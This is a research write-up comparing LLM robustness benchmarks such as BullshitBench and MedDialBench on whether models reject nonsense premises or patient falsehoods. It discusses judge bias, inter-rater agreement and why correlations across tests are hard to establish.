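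About 6% of the zero-scoring replies contained explicit signs that the model had noticed the problem. Giving those replies partial credit would raise OpenAI's average from 0.769 to 0.782 out of 2 and Anthropic's from 1.352 to 1.364, so their scoring can't explain the large gap between the two averages. It could matter more when measuring the effect of reasoning, because reasoning tended to make replies from non-Claude models longer, and a long helpful answer can outweigh a brief objection under the scoring rules.

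The judges also had different standards. GPT-5.2 scored OpenAI's models 0.26 points higher than the other two judges did, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored Anthropic's models slightly lower. Overall agreement (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.664) was just below 0.667, a common minimum for drawing even tentative conclusions. Small differences between models therefore mean little, but the difference between 91% and 37% is too large to dismiss.

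A willingness to object should help a model that hears an implausible claim from a patient or user, but it may not help against a plausible falsehood. The statement "it often climbs trees" is plausible, and the questioner can discover that it is false only by comparing it with other answers.

### Does a good score on one test predict a good score on another?

These studies report correlations within their own tests but not between different robustness tests. Even within a test, the behaviour that predicts success can change with the difficulty. In Huang and colleagues' logic problems, models whose first three questions were more often useful tended to gather enough information when one fact was missing (r = 0.60). When three facts were missing, that correlation fell to −0.05, while the correlation between the number of turns and gathering enough information rose from 0.19 to 0.66. With 14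 models, a correlation of 0.60 is compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.9.

A high correlation can also be trivial. Ashita Orbis found that the more often a model's results on individual questions matched those of Claude Sonnet 4.6, the higher its BullshitBench score (r = 0.965). Since Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded on almost every question, matching it mostly meant succeeding too.

A few models appear in more than one test, which allows a rough comparison. The next table combines BullshitBench results with the retained shares from MedDialBench's fabricating patients.

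| Model | Nonsense clearly rejected | Diagnostic accuracy retained |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37% | 66% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13% | 73% |

GPT-5.4 did best on both tests. DeepSeek accepted far more nonsense than Gemini but kept a larger share of its accuracy when patients lied. Three models are too few to establish a general pattern, and their reasoning settings may have differed between the tests.

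Results on ObfusQAte and SealQA don't closely match either. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1 kept between 38% and 40% of their accuracy when trivia questions included plausible wrong answers. On SealQA's Seal-Hard questions, search raised the two GPT models' accuracy by three to four percentage points but halved DeepSeek-R1's. Part of that difference may come from the search method, since the GPT models used ChatGPT's built-in search and DeepSeek-R1 received search results in its prompt.

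A proper comparison would run the same models on several tests and correlate their drops in score rather than their raw scores. Raw scores would probably correlate anyway, because a more capable model tends to do better at most things. It would also need many models. With five, as in MedDialBench, a correlation must exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, while with 20, about 0.44 is enough.

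Researchers should also split each test in half and check whether a model's loss on one half predicts its loss on the other. If it doesn't, the test is too noisy to measure a stable trait, and a low correlation with another test would be weak evidence that the two skills are unrelated.
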